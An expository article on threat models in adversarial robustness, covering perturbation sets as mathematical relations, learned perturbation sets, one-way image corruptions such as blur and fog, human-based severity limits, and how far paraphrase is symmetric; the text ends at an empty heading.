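# One-way image corruptions and two-way paraphrases as threat models

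## Perturbation sets as relations between inputs

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For a photograph, the label might be "dog" or "truck"; for a sentence from a medical report, it might be "favourable" or "unfavourable". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A slight change to the input can change their output even when no person would answer differently. Work on robustness tries to prevent this, and begins with a threat model, a statement of which altered inputs the classifier must withstand.

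For any input x, the perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the threat model allows, and x itself is their source. A classifier h is robust at x if it gives every member of S(x) the correct label of x. An attacker looks for an exception. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, write the attacker's problem in its usual form:

maximize ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

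where y is the correct label of the source and ℓ is a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse.

Two inputs serve as examples throughout. The first is a sharp daylight photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, given to a classifier that names the main object in a picture. The second is the sentence "Most patients tolerated the drug well", given to a classifier that labels statements about a drug trial as favourable or unfavourable. A threat model for the photograph might allow the same scene in fog, and one for the sentence might allow "The majority of patients tolerated the drug well".

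### From sets to relations

The perturbation relation is the set of all ordered pairs (x, x′) in which x is the source input and x′ is an altered version in S(x). Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) start from this relation in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They let R be any set of pairs of inputs and define the neighbourhood of x as N(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}, which is the same as S(x). The attacker receives a natural example x with label c and picks any y from N(x). The learner sees only y and must predict c. If R pairs each input only with itself, this is ordinary learning with no attacker. If R₂ contains every pair in R₁, it describes an attacker at least as strong, and Cullina and colleagues prove that the lowest error any classifier can reach under R₂ is at least as high as the lowest error under R₁.

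Apart from a technical condition, they require only that N(x) never be empty. Later, in a theorem about classifiers with a flat boundary, they also assume that the allowed changes form a convex set symmetric about zero. A threat model can therefore have any of the properties below, or none.

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Every a is related to itself | "is at most a year older than" |
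| Symmetric | If a is related to b, then b is related to a | "is married to" |
| Transitive | If a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c | "is an ancestor of" |
| Equivalence relation | Reflexive, symmetric and transitive | "has the same birthday as" |
| Preorder | Reflexive and transitive | "is at least as tall as" |
| Tolerance relation | Reflexive and symmetric, but not necessarily transitive | "lives within a mile of" |

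An equivalence relation sorts everything into separate groups, as birthdays sort people into 366. A tolerance relation does not, because neighbourhoods overlap. For example, two people can each live within a mile of a third person but a mile and a half from each other. A relation is one-way, or directional, if it can hold from a to b without holding from b to a, such as "is an ancestor of".

The familiar threat model for images is a tolerance relation. A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, commonly from 0 to 255, that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. If the threat model allows each number to change by at most 8, the set S(x) is a "ball" of radius 8 around x, where the distance between two images is their largest difference in any single number. The dog photograph belongs to its own ball. If a second picture is within 8 of the dog photograph, the dog photograph is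 also within 8 of that picture, so the relation is symmetric. But two allowed changes can add up to one that is not allowed, such as when a value rises from 100 to 108 and then from 108 to 116.

Pixel values can differ by at most 255, so a chain of 32 steps, each changing every value by at most 8, can turn any photograph into any other of the same size, including the dog into a truck. The transitive closure of a relation links any two inputs joined by a chain of allowed steps, so here it links all photographs of the same size. A classifier robust over the closure would have to give them all the same label.

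The ball is symmetric because it has the same size around every source. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, give up that uniformity for programs that control simulated robots, because sensitivity to error varies. In a trial with a one-legged robot, a constant error of 0.2 in the height reading cut the mean reward from 3,548 to 2,169, while the same error in the reading of the torso's angle left it at 3,576. They therefore give each reading its own margin rᵢ(s), which depends on the robot's current state s, and look for the largest margins that keep the loss of reward within a chosen tolerance. A robot about to fall needs tighter margins than a steady one. Suppose a steady state has a margin of 0.3 and a precarious state, 0.2 away, has a margin of 0.1. The margins then allow the steady state to be misread as the precarious one, but not the reverse. This one-way relation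 is a side effect of letting the size of the set depend on the source.

### Learning the set from examples

Fog on a lawn has no convenient formula. Wong and Kolter describe S(x) informally as the examples "considered to be equivalent to x", and they propose to learn it where nobody can write it down. Their method needs pairs (x, x̃), in which x̃ is an altered version of x: the dog photograph and the same photograph in fog, say. From many such pairs they train a generator g(z, x), a network that takes a source x and a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and produces an altered version of x. The code determines which alteration comes out. Limiting the length of the code gives the learned perturbation set:

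S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The radius ε is a bound, like the 8 used for pixels, but it limits the code rather than the change in the picture.

For the generator they use a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, which combines three networks. The encoder receives both x and x̃ and produces a range of plausible codes for the alteration between them, in the form of a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The prior network produces such a range from x alone. The decoder receives x and a code drawn from the encoder's range, and has to rebuild x̃. Training improves the rebuilding and at the same time pulls the encoder's range towards the prior network's, with a penalty known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty matters because later, when a new source arrives, there is no altered version for the encoder to work from. At that point only the prior network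 and the decoder remain in use, and the set becomes

S(x) = {g(z, x) : z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε},

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread from the prior network. Trained on pictures that a standard dataset of image corruptions had degraded, the generator also produced blends, for example a gradual passage from fog through blur to coarse pixels.

This formula guarantees none of the properties in the table. Even reflexivity may fail, because the source belongs to its own set only if some code reproduces it. As for symmetry, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which builds on the CVAE sets, points out that the factor σ(x) makes the effective radius differ from source to source. The robot's margins varied in the same way. Wong and Kolter use the word "equivalent" for what they intend the members of S(x) to be, but that does not make the learned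 relation an equivalence relation.

### Two tests of what the set includes

Wong and Kolter set two criteria for a learned set, each stated for a real pair (x, x̃). The first, the necessary subset property, holds with approximation error at most δ if

there is an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between inputs. To measure it, one searches the ball of codes for the one that comes closest to the real alteration, that is, one computes the minimum of d(g(z, x), x̃) over ‖z‖ ≤ ε. An attacker should have every real alteration available, at least nearly, and this criterion expresses that.

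The second criterion, sufficient likelihood, applies when one draws codes at random. Let p_ε be a probability distribution over the codes in the ball, and let each output θ = g(z, x) be the centre of a small cloud of probability p_θ over images. The property holds at level δ if

E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ, with z drawn from p_ε and θ = g(z, x).

Real alterations must occur often enough. This is useful for data augmentation (adding artificial variants to the training examples), where the average case matters more than the worst.

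Wong and Kolter then prove that training a CVAE well secures both. Suppose training raises the average log-likelihood of the rebuilt x̃ to at least R and brings the divergence in the i-th number of the code down to K_i. Let r be the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard bell curve's probability, and m the number of values in the input. Then some code within radius

ε = Br + √(ΣK_i)

rebuilds x̃ with squared error at most

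δ = −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α),

where B depends only on the K_i. At the theoretical limit of training, δ shrinks to zero and ε to r, though Wong and Kolter add that real networks may never reach that limit. For a code drawn at random their bound is looser, by a factor that grows exponentially with the K_i. The first proof rests on a simple fact about averages: if the error is small on average over the encoder's range of codes, then at least one code near the centre has a small error.

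The argument guarantees only one good code and leaves the other codes unconstrained. Both tests check whether the set includes real alterations, but not whether it excludes false ones. If S(x) contained every possible image, it would pass the first test with zero approximation error, because every real alteration would be in the set. Adding members to a set can never increase this error. The second test is an average, so wrong members do lower the score, but only weakly. If one code in a hundred, by probability, turned the dog into a truck, the likelihood of the foggy dog would fall by at most one per cent, and it would fall just as much if those codes produced a good picture of the dog in snow.

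Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². For a = 100, the function peaks at 100, but its average over a standard normal distribution is below 0.01. They also report overapproximation error, the greatest distance between x̃ and any member of S(x), but decline to make it a criterion. Their reason is sound but limited. A set of rotated and shifted handwritten digits ought to contain members far from any given rotation, so distance alone does not show that a member is wrong.

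The overapproximation error is still informative, because it can differ widely between perturbation sets with similar approximation errors. For simple pixel noise on handwritten digits, two trained generators came almost equally close to the real alterations, with approximation errors of 0.25 and 0.27, but their overapproximation errors were 0.65 and 0.35.

### A preference for sets that are too large

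The choice of radius reflects the same preference. For each held-out pair, Wong and Kolter measure how far the centre of the encoder's range lies from the prior network's mean, in units of the prior's spread. They set ε to the largest of these distances, so a single unusual pair can determine the size of every perturbation set. On the corrupted images this gave a radius of 28, although half of the codes for real corruptions lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. They accept that a ball this large will include changes absent from the data, some of them unwanted. They argue that for adversarial attacks a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, because a small one leaves the threat model underspecified.

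The ordering of relations by Cullina and colleagues partly supports this, since a classifier that withstands every pair in a larger relation also withstands every pair in a smaller one. But their measure of error compares the classifier's output on the altered input with the label of the source. If the relation links the dog to a truck, the classifier must call the truck a dog or be counted wrong, and training cannot remove the conflict. How much this matters depends on what the surplus members are like. For pictures, Wong and Kolter judged that even the members an attacker had singled out looked like reasonable corruptions. The surplus matters more for sentences, since "Few patients tolerated the drug well" is one word away from the source and is an ordinary sentence.

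### Later uses of the idea

The 2020 paper introduced learning a perturbation set from pairs. Wong and Kolter note that the most closely related work was a concurrent model by Alexander Robey and colleagues, which translated images from one dataset into the style of another without needing pairs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) continues in that direction. Its generative models learn natural variation already present in the data, whereas most earlier work with generators built artificial disturbances to fool a network.

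Researchers still prove properties of classifiers over the learned set itself. The Marabou team, whose benchmark appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), joined a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. The perturbation is shear, a sideways slant. Entrants have to prove that the classifier is right on every image the generator can make from one fixed digit and a ball of codes whose centre is set by a prior network. A successful proof covers all of these images, even any that are not properly slanted digits.

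Other recent work uses the ball of codes without the pairs. In *SPARTA* (2025), the input is a written query that tells a model which part of an image to mark out. A pretrained text autoencoder turns the query into a vector. The method samples vectors around it, decodes them into sentences, and searches these for paraphrases that make the model perform worse. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies a bounded disturbance to the code behind a generated image and uses small classifiers to detect whether any of a list of concepts in the image has changed. This provides a check for wrong members that Wong and Kolter's criteria lack, although it can only find changes in the listed concepts and is only as reliable as the classifiers. Chen and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter's approach as the one that learns its sets, but derive their own from the behaviour of the control program instead of from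 examples of alterations.

### Preserving meaning and preserving the label

Whether a member of S(x) is wrong depends on what the set is supposed to preserve. A set is label-preserving if every member has the same correct label as the source. It is meaning-preserving if every member has the same meaning as the source, to the precision the task needs. "All patients tolerated the drug well" is as favourable as the original, so it keeps the label, but it changes the meaning because a single patient with a bad reaction would make it false and leave the original true. "Few patients tolerated the drug well" changes both the label and the meaning. Replacing the lawn in the photograph with sand changes what the picture shows, but the label "dog" is still correct.

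How precisely a paraphrase must preserve meaning depends on the task. Someone sorting trial reports into two piles can treat "most" and "all" as the same, but someone compiling rates of side effects cannot. Preserving the label is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning, as long as the correct label depends only on what the input says. This does not hold for a classifier that judges whether a text is in plain English, because a faithful rewording can change that label.

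"Has the same correct label as" is an equivalence relation, so if every step in a chain of alterations preserves the label, the whole chain does too, however long it is. But if each step preserves meaning only to a given precision, the whole chain may not preserve it to that precision.

In practice the two notions are easily confused. Wong and Kolter speak of examples equivalent to x, but the attacker's problem contains only the label y. The safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio and colleagues contributed to the same 2025 competition, shows this more clearly. They took sentences from two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one on medical safety, and generated what they describe as meaning-preserving variants. They made some by altering characters or words, and used the language model Vicuna to vary whole sentences. Another model turned each variant into a list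 of numbers, and they found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variants of one source sentence. For each of the 1,080 boxes used in the competition, the entrant must prove that the classifier assigns the positive label to every point inside.

Such a proof establishes that the label stays constant over the box. It does not show that the language model's rewordings kept the meaning, or that the box contains no sentences with a different meaning. *NLP Verification* (2024), the methodological study behind the benchmark, uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of numbers and the meanings it is supposed to represent. The study proposes metrics for reporting this gap, including one for how well a verified region generalises to newly generated rewordings of the sentences in it.

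## Image corruption as a one-way relation

A program can add fog to a sharp photograph of a dog, but adding more fog never restores the sharp photograph. The perturbation relation for fog therefore contains the pair (sharp, foggy) but not (foggy, sharp). Most image corruptions are one-way in this sense, usually because they discard information.

Suppose a program converts a photograph to greyscale by replacing the red, green and blue values of each pixel with their average. A brown pixel with the values 120, 80 and 40 becomes 80, and so does a blue pixel with the values 40, 80 and 120. Photographs of a brown dog and a blue dog can therefore become the same grey picture.

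Gaussian blur discards information less obviously. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve of width σ, measured in pixels. If an image has stripes one pixel wide that alternate between values of 98 and 158, a blur with σ = 1 brings every value within half a unit of 128, and rounding to whole numbers leaves a flat grey. Fainter stripes with the same average become the same grey. Exact arithmetic would in principle make it possible to recover the stripes, but image files normally store whole numbers.

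The step back from a degraded picture to a clean one is restoration, and it has to guess. A program that colours the grey dog will probably choose brown, because it has seen many brown dogs and no blue ones. That knowledge comes from other pictures. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) draws corruption as a diagram in which the clean image, the type of corruption and its severity together determine the corrupted image. Nothing else about the scene enters. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

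I(y; r(x′)) ≤ I(y; x′) ≤ I(y; x),

where x is the clean picture, x′ the corrupted one, r(x′) the restored one, y the correct label, and I(y; x) the amount that x reveals about y. Restoration can make a picture easier to read, but it cannot add information about this particular dog.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, uses scales of noise and blur that run from level 0, the clean image, to level 14, a completely black one. At level 14, every source image becomes the same black image, so the original cannot be recovered from it.

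Removing information from a picture does not always make it harder for a given model. In the typography recognition tests in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), light JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53.5% to 61.8%. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, found that average harm rose with severity for all 23 corruptions, but cautions that this need not hold for every image or model. Error rates therefore do not reveal which of two pictures is the source.

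### The common-corruptions benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, the standard collection of such alterations, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large dataset for object recognition, and applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and many imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, motion blur comes from a moving camera, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens or window. The fog pattern differs from picture to picture. They also saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so compression corrupted each noisy picture a second time.

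They score a classifier f by its average performance,

E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], with the corruption c drawn from a set C,

whereas the attacker's problem concerns the worst case. The label y belongs to the clean picture, so the score assumes that the label survives. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) puts this into its definition: common corruptions change the appearance of images but not their semantic content. At high severity the assumption is doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering a vision model's internal representations, leaves out level 5 because it often obscures the object.

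Wong and Kolter trained their generator on level 5 alone. They used CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark for CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures 32 pixels wide and high in ten classes. They left out the three noise types as too similar to ordinary pixel noise and kept 12 corruptions:

- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- snow, frost and fog;
- changes of brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

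Wong and Kolter applied 12 corruptions to 50,000 training pictures, producing 600,000 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich had meant the dataset for testing and asked researchers not to train on it, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge in a footnote that training was not its intended use. They kept three further corruptions, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, for testing on types the generator had not seen. The 12 corruptions lowered the accuracy of a classifier with standard training from 95.2% on clean pictures to 67.0% on corrupted ones.

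Because the generator was trained without mild examples of any corruption, reducing its radius ε removes whole types of corruption rather than making each type milder. Wong and Kolter found that each type occupies its own range of code lengths. Reducing the radius to 5 keeps all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but removes frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur.

### Applying a corruption more than once

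A formula that defines a corruption also determines the result of applying it twice. Converting an image to greyscale a second time changes nothing, because the three values of each pixel are already equal. The relation "x′ is either x or the greyscale version of x" is therefore transitive. It is also reflexive, so it is a preorder, and it is one-way.

For corruptions with an adjustable setting, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, supply the general condition. Let φ(x, α) be the result of transforming the image x with setting α. They call the transformation resolvable if for each α there is a function γ_α such that

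φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β))

for every image x and every setting β. Two applications then amount to a single application with some other setting. The function γ_α must also be injective (it never sends two settings to the same one) and smooth, with a derivative that never vanishes. If γ_α(β) is simply α + β, the transformation is additive.

Li and colleagues prove that Gaussian blur is additive when α stands for the variance σ². Blurring twice with σ = 1 gives a variance of 2, the same as blurring once with σ = √2. If the program rounds pixel values between blurs, the rule holds only approximately.

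A brightness shift, which adds the same number b to every pixel, is also additive, but a shift of −20 undoes a shift of +20. Further blurring cannot sharpen a picture in this way because a blur's variance is never negative. A brightness shift can no longer be fully reversed once pixels clip at the ends of the scale. Raising a value of 230 by 40 should give 270, but the file stores 255, and subtracting 40 then gives 215 instead of 230.

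Combining brightness with contrast gives a case that is resolvable without being additive. Li and colleagues define the combined change as eᵏ(x + b), which adds b and then multiplies by eᵏ. Applying it with settings (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂).

The contrast settings add up, but the second brightness shift adds less to the combined shift if the first step raised the contrast. For example, adding 10, doubling the values and then adding 10 again is the same as adding 15 and then doubling.

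If the threat model allows blur of any strength, including none, every chain of blurs is itself an allowed blur. The relation is then reflexive and transitive, which makes it a preorder, and it is also one-way. If blur is capped at σ = 1, two allowed blurs can combine to σ ≈ 1.41, which exceeds the cap, so the relation is no longer transitive. It is still not symmetric. Brightness shifts without clipping give a symmetric relation when both directions are allowed, because an equal and opposite shift restores the image. This is an equivalence relation if the shifts are unlimited and a tolerance relation if they are capped at 20 in either direction. If the threat model allows only brightening, the relation is one-way even though no information is lost.

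The transitive closure of the capped blur is the unlimited blur, since enough small steps reach any variance. The closure of pixel changes of at most 8 linked the dog photograph to the truck photograph, but no chain of blurs leads from the dog to the truck. With repeated blurring, each photograph approaches a uniform image of its average colour. If the two averages match, both chains end in the same image after rounding, and no classifier can correctly give that image both labels.

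Noise also accumulates. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 twice gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14.1, if no pixel clips. But the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so the exact noise that would restore the clean picture is as probable as the noise that corrupted it. Noise is one-way in practice because noisy pictures vastly outnumber clean ones, and fresh noise almost never cancels existing noise. This symmetry fits Wong and Kolter's reason for leaving noise out, since the pixel ball is also symmetric.

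Hendrycks and Dietterich faced the same accumulation in a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames. For motion blur, snow, brightness, rotation and several other changes, each frame is made by altering the previous one. A picture might slide sideways one pixel at a time, and they note that such small steps do not take it far from ordinary images. In the noise sequences, however, each frame is made by adding noise to the clean picture. If the noise had accumulated over thirty steps, its standard deviation would have been about 5.5 times that of one step.

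### Where to set the limit

Enough blur erases the difference between a dog and a truck, so a threat model needs a maximum severity. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human decisions to set this limit, so a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either.

Δᵥ measures a corruption's severity by its visible effect instead of by the program's setting, because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening makes an object easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one. Δᵥ equals 1 − VIF, where visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A value of 0 means no visible loss and 1 means total loss. If the change is invisible or improves the picture, Δᵥ is 0. The measure is therefore one-way as well. Raising the contrast can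 count as no change, while lowering it again counts as damage.

About 2,000 participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues grouped the altered pictures by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. Four of the transformations appeared in experiments on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10:

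| Corruption | Limit on Δᵥ, ImageNet | Limit on Δᵥ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The figure for brightness on ImageNet is slightly uncertain, since the paper's text gives 0.8. All the limits are lower for CIFAR-10, whose pictures look blurry to people even when clean. A limit found on one dataset does not carry over to another, as Hu and colleagues stress. The limit also depends on whether people's accuracy or their answers must stay the same. For contrast on ImageNet, people's answers began to differ from those they gave for the originals at a Δᵥ of only 0.28, well before their accuracy fell.

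The five severity levels of the common-corruptions benchmark do not follow these limits. On CIFAR-10, brightness and frost go beyond the human limit, while contrast and JPEG compression stop short of it. Wong and Kolter used the highest level, so they probably gave their generator some frosted and brightened pictures that people would misjudge at a glance. It is hard to estimate how many, because Hu's participants only had to separate cars from everything else. Even on clean pictures with all ten classes, *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) found an average human accuracy of only 93.91%.

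Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 possible answers. For every corruption they report, participants' accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. The curves were statistically indistinguishable among the four kinds of noise, and also among five kinds of blur, which suggests that one human limit could serve for each group. Networks' performance, however, differed between corruptions in the same group.

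Shen and colleagues also divided the range of Δᵥ into 40 intervals and checked how many ImageNet-C covers. Coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark has almost no images with Δᵥ below 0.5, so a good average score for this corruption is weak evidence of how well a model handles mild noise.

People struggle beyond the turning point, but the label can still be recoverable there. With Gaussian noise above a Δᵥ of 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people, although none matched people over the whole range. A human limit is therefore a reasonable standard to require of a machine.

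Other studies gave people different tasks and found different limits. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025), a paper on a visual similarity measure, places the just-noticeable rotation at 2.3° to 3.2°, far too small to make a dog unrecognisable. Participants in *RobustSpring* (2025) saw three versions of a film frame and chose the most "reasonably" corrupted one, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's levels 87.14% of the time on average. In *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), 30 volunteers identified the action in video clips with picture and sound both corrupted at severity 5, and were right about 89% of the time. This shows that level 5 need not destroy the label, but video with sound offers more clues than one small photograph, so the result is only weak evidence about CIFAR-10.

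Without a limit, a test can also reward a model for ignoring the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures in seven steps until object outlines disappeared, and asked three models questions about them. Many answers stayed the same throughout. On one benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy on the questions whose answers never changed stayed at 93.3%. The models evidently didn't need the lost detail to answer those questions.

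### Two-way changes to images, one-way changes to text

Whether a relation between images is one-way depends on the particular transformation. Rotating the dog photograph by 15° and then by −15° returns almost the original. Some of the corners may be missing, and fine detail is a little softer because the program interpolates, computing each new pixel from several old ones. Li and colleagues point out that, because of interpolation, two rotations of 15° do not exactly equal one of 30°, so rotation is not resolvable. The difference is slight, though, and a threat model that allows rotations of up to 15° in either direction is very nearly symmetric. A change of lighting can also go in either direction.

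Whether a corruption is one-way can depend on a detail of the program. If the program slides a picture to the right and fills the gap on the left with black, sliding it back does not recover the part that went over the edge. Li and colleagues count sliding as additive if the program fills the gap with a reflection of the picture, but not if it fills the gap with black.

Some text edits are also one-way. Deleting the first word of either "Most patients tolerated the drug well" or "Few patients tolerated the drug well" leaves "patients tolerated the drug well". Anyone who restores the missing word has to guess, and a wrong guess can change the label from favourable to unfavourable. Deletion also behaves like blur when repeated. A rule that allows removing any number of words is transitive, and repeated deletion ends in an empty sentence, the counterpart of the black image. A rule that allows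 removing only one word is not transitive, because two steps remove two words.

*Which Source Wins?* (2026) degrades both text and images to find out which a model relies on when they conflict. It blurs the images increasingly and adds noise at the higher levels. In the texts, a program selects each non-space character with a probability of 8%, 18% or 35%, depending on the level. On average, it deletes half of the selected characters and replaces the rest with random letters or digits. In the 32-letter sentence about the drug, this alters about three letters at the mildest level and eleven at the harshest. Running the harshest level twice would leave only about 42% of the letters unselected. A random replacement might restore a letter that an earlier one had changed, but the program never inserts characters, so it cannot undo a deletion.

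The text changes in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* range from synonym substitution through random character errors to masking the whole text. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" is roughly reversible, but masking is not, so a single study of text includes both two-way and one-way relations.

Scanning loses information in a similar way. If a program that converts scanned pages to text reads "rn" as "m", both "modern" and "modem" come out as "modem". Poor image quality makes such confusions more likely because it removes the fine detail that separates similar shapes. *Reading ≠ Seeing* offers indirect evidence from a test of models on typographic features, such as the font, in images of text. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of three models on clean images at 66.7%, lost 17.3 percentage points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. The study attributes these drops to the loss of fine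 detail in the letters. The test does not show how many words a scanner would misread.

Summarising can be one-way even when the summary contains no errors. "Most patients tolerated the drug well" is a fair summary of a report that 88 of 100 patients had no side effects, and also of a report that 61 of 100 had none. The summary follows from either report but implies neither, so rewording it can't supply the exact rate if the task needs it.

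## How far paraphrase is symmetric

Paraphrasing is stricter than summarising, at least by definition, because the original and the reworded sentence must each entail the other. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2010) defines paraphrases this way, where one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would conclude that the second is most likely true.

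In logical notation, let φ₁ and φ₂ stand for the meanings of the two texts, and B for the knowledge that all speakers of the language share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁.

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the right side is true whenever the left side is. Swapping the two texts only swaps the two halves of the condition, so the relation is symmetric by definition.

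Entailment can be one-way. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if the background knowledge B contains the rule that anything a person paints is that person's work. The second sentence does not entail the first under this rule, because a person's work may also be a symphony. But if B also contains the fact that the Mona Lisa is a painting, and the rule that a painting is the work of whoever painted it and of nobody else, each sentence entails the other. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that it is sometimes unclear what belongs in B, and in those cases it is also unclear whether two sentences are paraphrases.

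### Approximately the same meaning

Linguists mostly accept a looser definition. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, use "quasi-paraphrases" for sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. This relation is symmetric too, since if one sentence means roughly the same as another, the reverse is also true. In the terms used earlier for images, it is a tolerance relation. But it allows small differences in meaning, including some that run in only one direction.

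Bhagat and Hovy sort quasi-paraphrases into 25 classes and join the paired examples in every class with a two-way arrow. One class replaces a word with a more general or more specific one, as in "Pat is flying in this weekend" and "Pat is flying in this Saturday". The second sentence entails the first, but not the reverse. Another class pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". Neither sentence entails the other, because talks can fail and need not continue after a purchase.

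To test the classes, they applied nearly every kind of change to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether each result was a paraphrase. The annotators accepted 95% of the changes that substituted a synonym, 80% of those that substituted a more general or more specific term, and 70% of those that replaced an action with its effect, the class that includes the Google example. Each figure comes from only 20 judgements. The 80% figure combines both directions, so it does not show whether the annotators accepted removing a detail more readily than adding one.

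### Lost details

The bridge example of Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis shows how small a one-way difference can be. "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" implies that the bridge is finished, but "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" could be true while work is still under way. The first sentence therefore supports the second, but not quite the reverse. Most people would accept the pair as paraphrases, and Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis note that paraphrase research usually ignores such fine distinctions.

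Leaving out a phrase has a larger effect. In a sentence-compression example from the same survey, a person shortened "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said" to "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend". The short version follows from the long one, but nobody could recover the hearing or the day from it. Similarly, "Most patients tolerated the drug well" implies "Most patients tolerated the drug", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. A threat model that only lets an attacker drop details is therefore one-way, even if people would accept each result as a paraphrase.

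Omissions of this kind are common in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a standard collection of 5,800 sentence pairs from news reports. *Paraphrase and translation* (Santos and Barreiro, 2025) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues, who found at least one phrase missing from the reworded version in almost 90% of the pairs labelled as paraphrases. This figure does not measure one-way entailment, since a missing phrase may be redundant, or each sentence may lack something that the other contains. Bhagat and Hovy drew half of their sample of natural paraphrases from the same corpus and found that replacing a term with a more general or more specific one made up only 3% of the changes in that half. But they discarded every phrase that had no counterpart in the other sentence, so their count leaves out omissions.

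### Asking about each direction separately

Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, tested whether sentences that people call paraphrases entail each other. They wrote 13 sentences about education, technology and language. For each one, 15 people each wrote two sentences that would be true given the original and two that would be false. Gold and colleagues combined the resulting 780 sentences into pairs and chose 520 pairs for annotation.

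Gold and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the two sentences in each pair had approximately the same meaning. In a separate task, they asked whether the first sentence made the second one true, and they ran this task once with the sentences in each order. Ten workers answered each question about each pair, and a pair received a label if at least 60% of them voted for it.

Of the 160 pairs that the workers labelled as paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction and 8% in neither. One pair without entailment was "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere". Eight of the ten workers called these paraphrases, although having a better chance of something does not mean getting it. But 94% of the pairs with two-way entailment were also paraphrases.

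The 28% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of one-way paraphrase. A pair counts as one-way even if six workers find entailment in one direction and five find it in the other. Close votes were common. Of the entailment questions on which at least half the workers said yes, 17% split evenly and so missed the label. Gold and colleagues also asked the paraphrase question in only one order, so their data cannot show whether people judge sameness symmetrically.

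The workers also judged separately whether one sentence was more specific than the other, and they found a difference in 73% of the paraphrase pairs and 72% of the pairs with two-way entailment. So one sentence can seem more specific to people than another without carrying information that the other lacks.

### Labels that record direction

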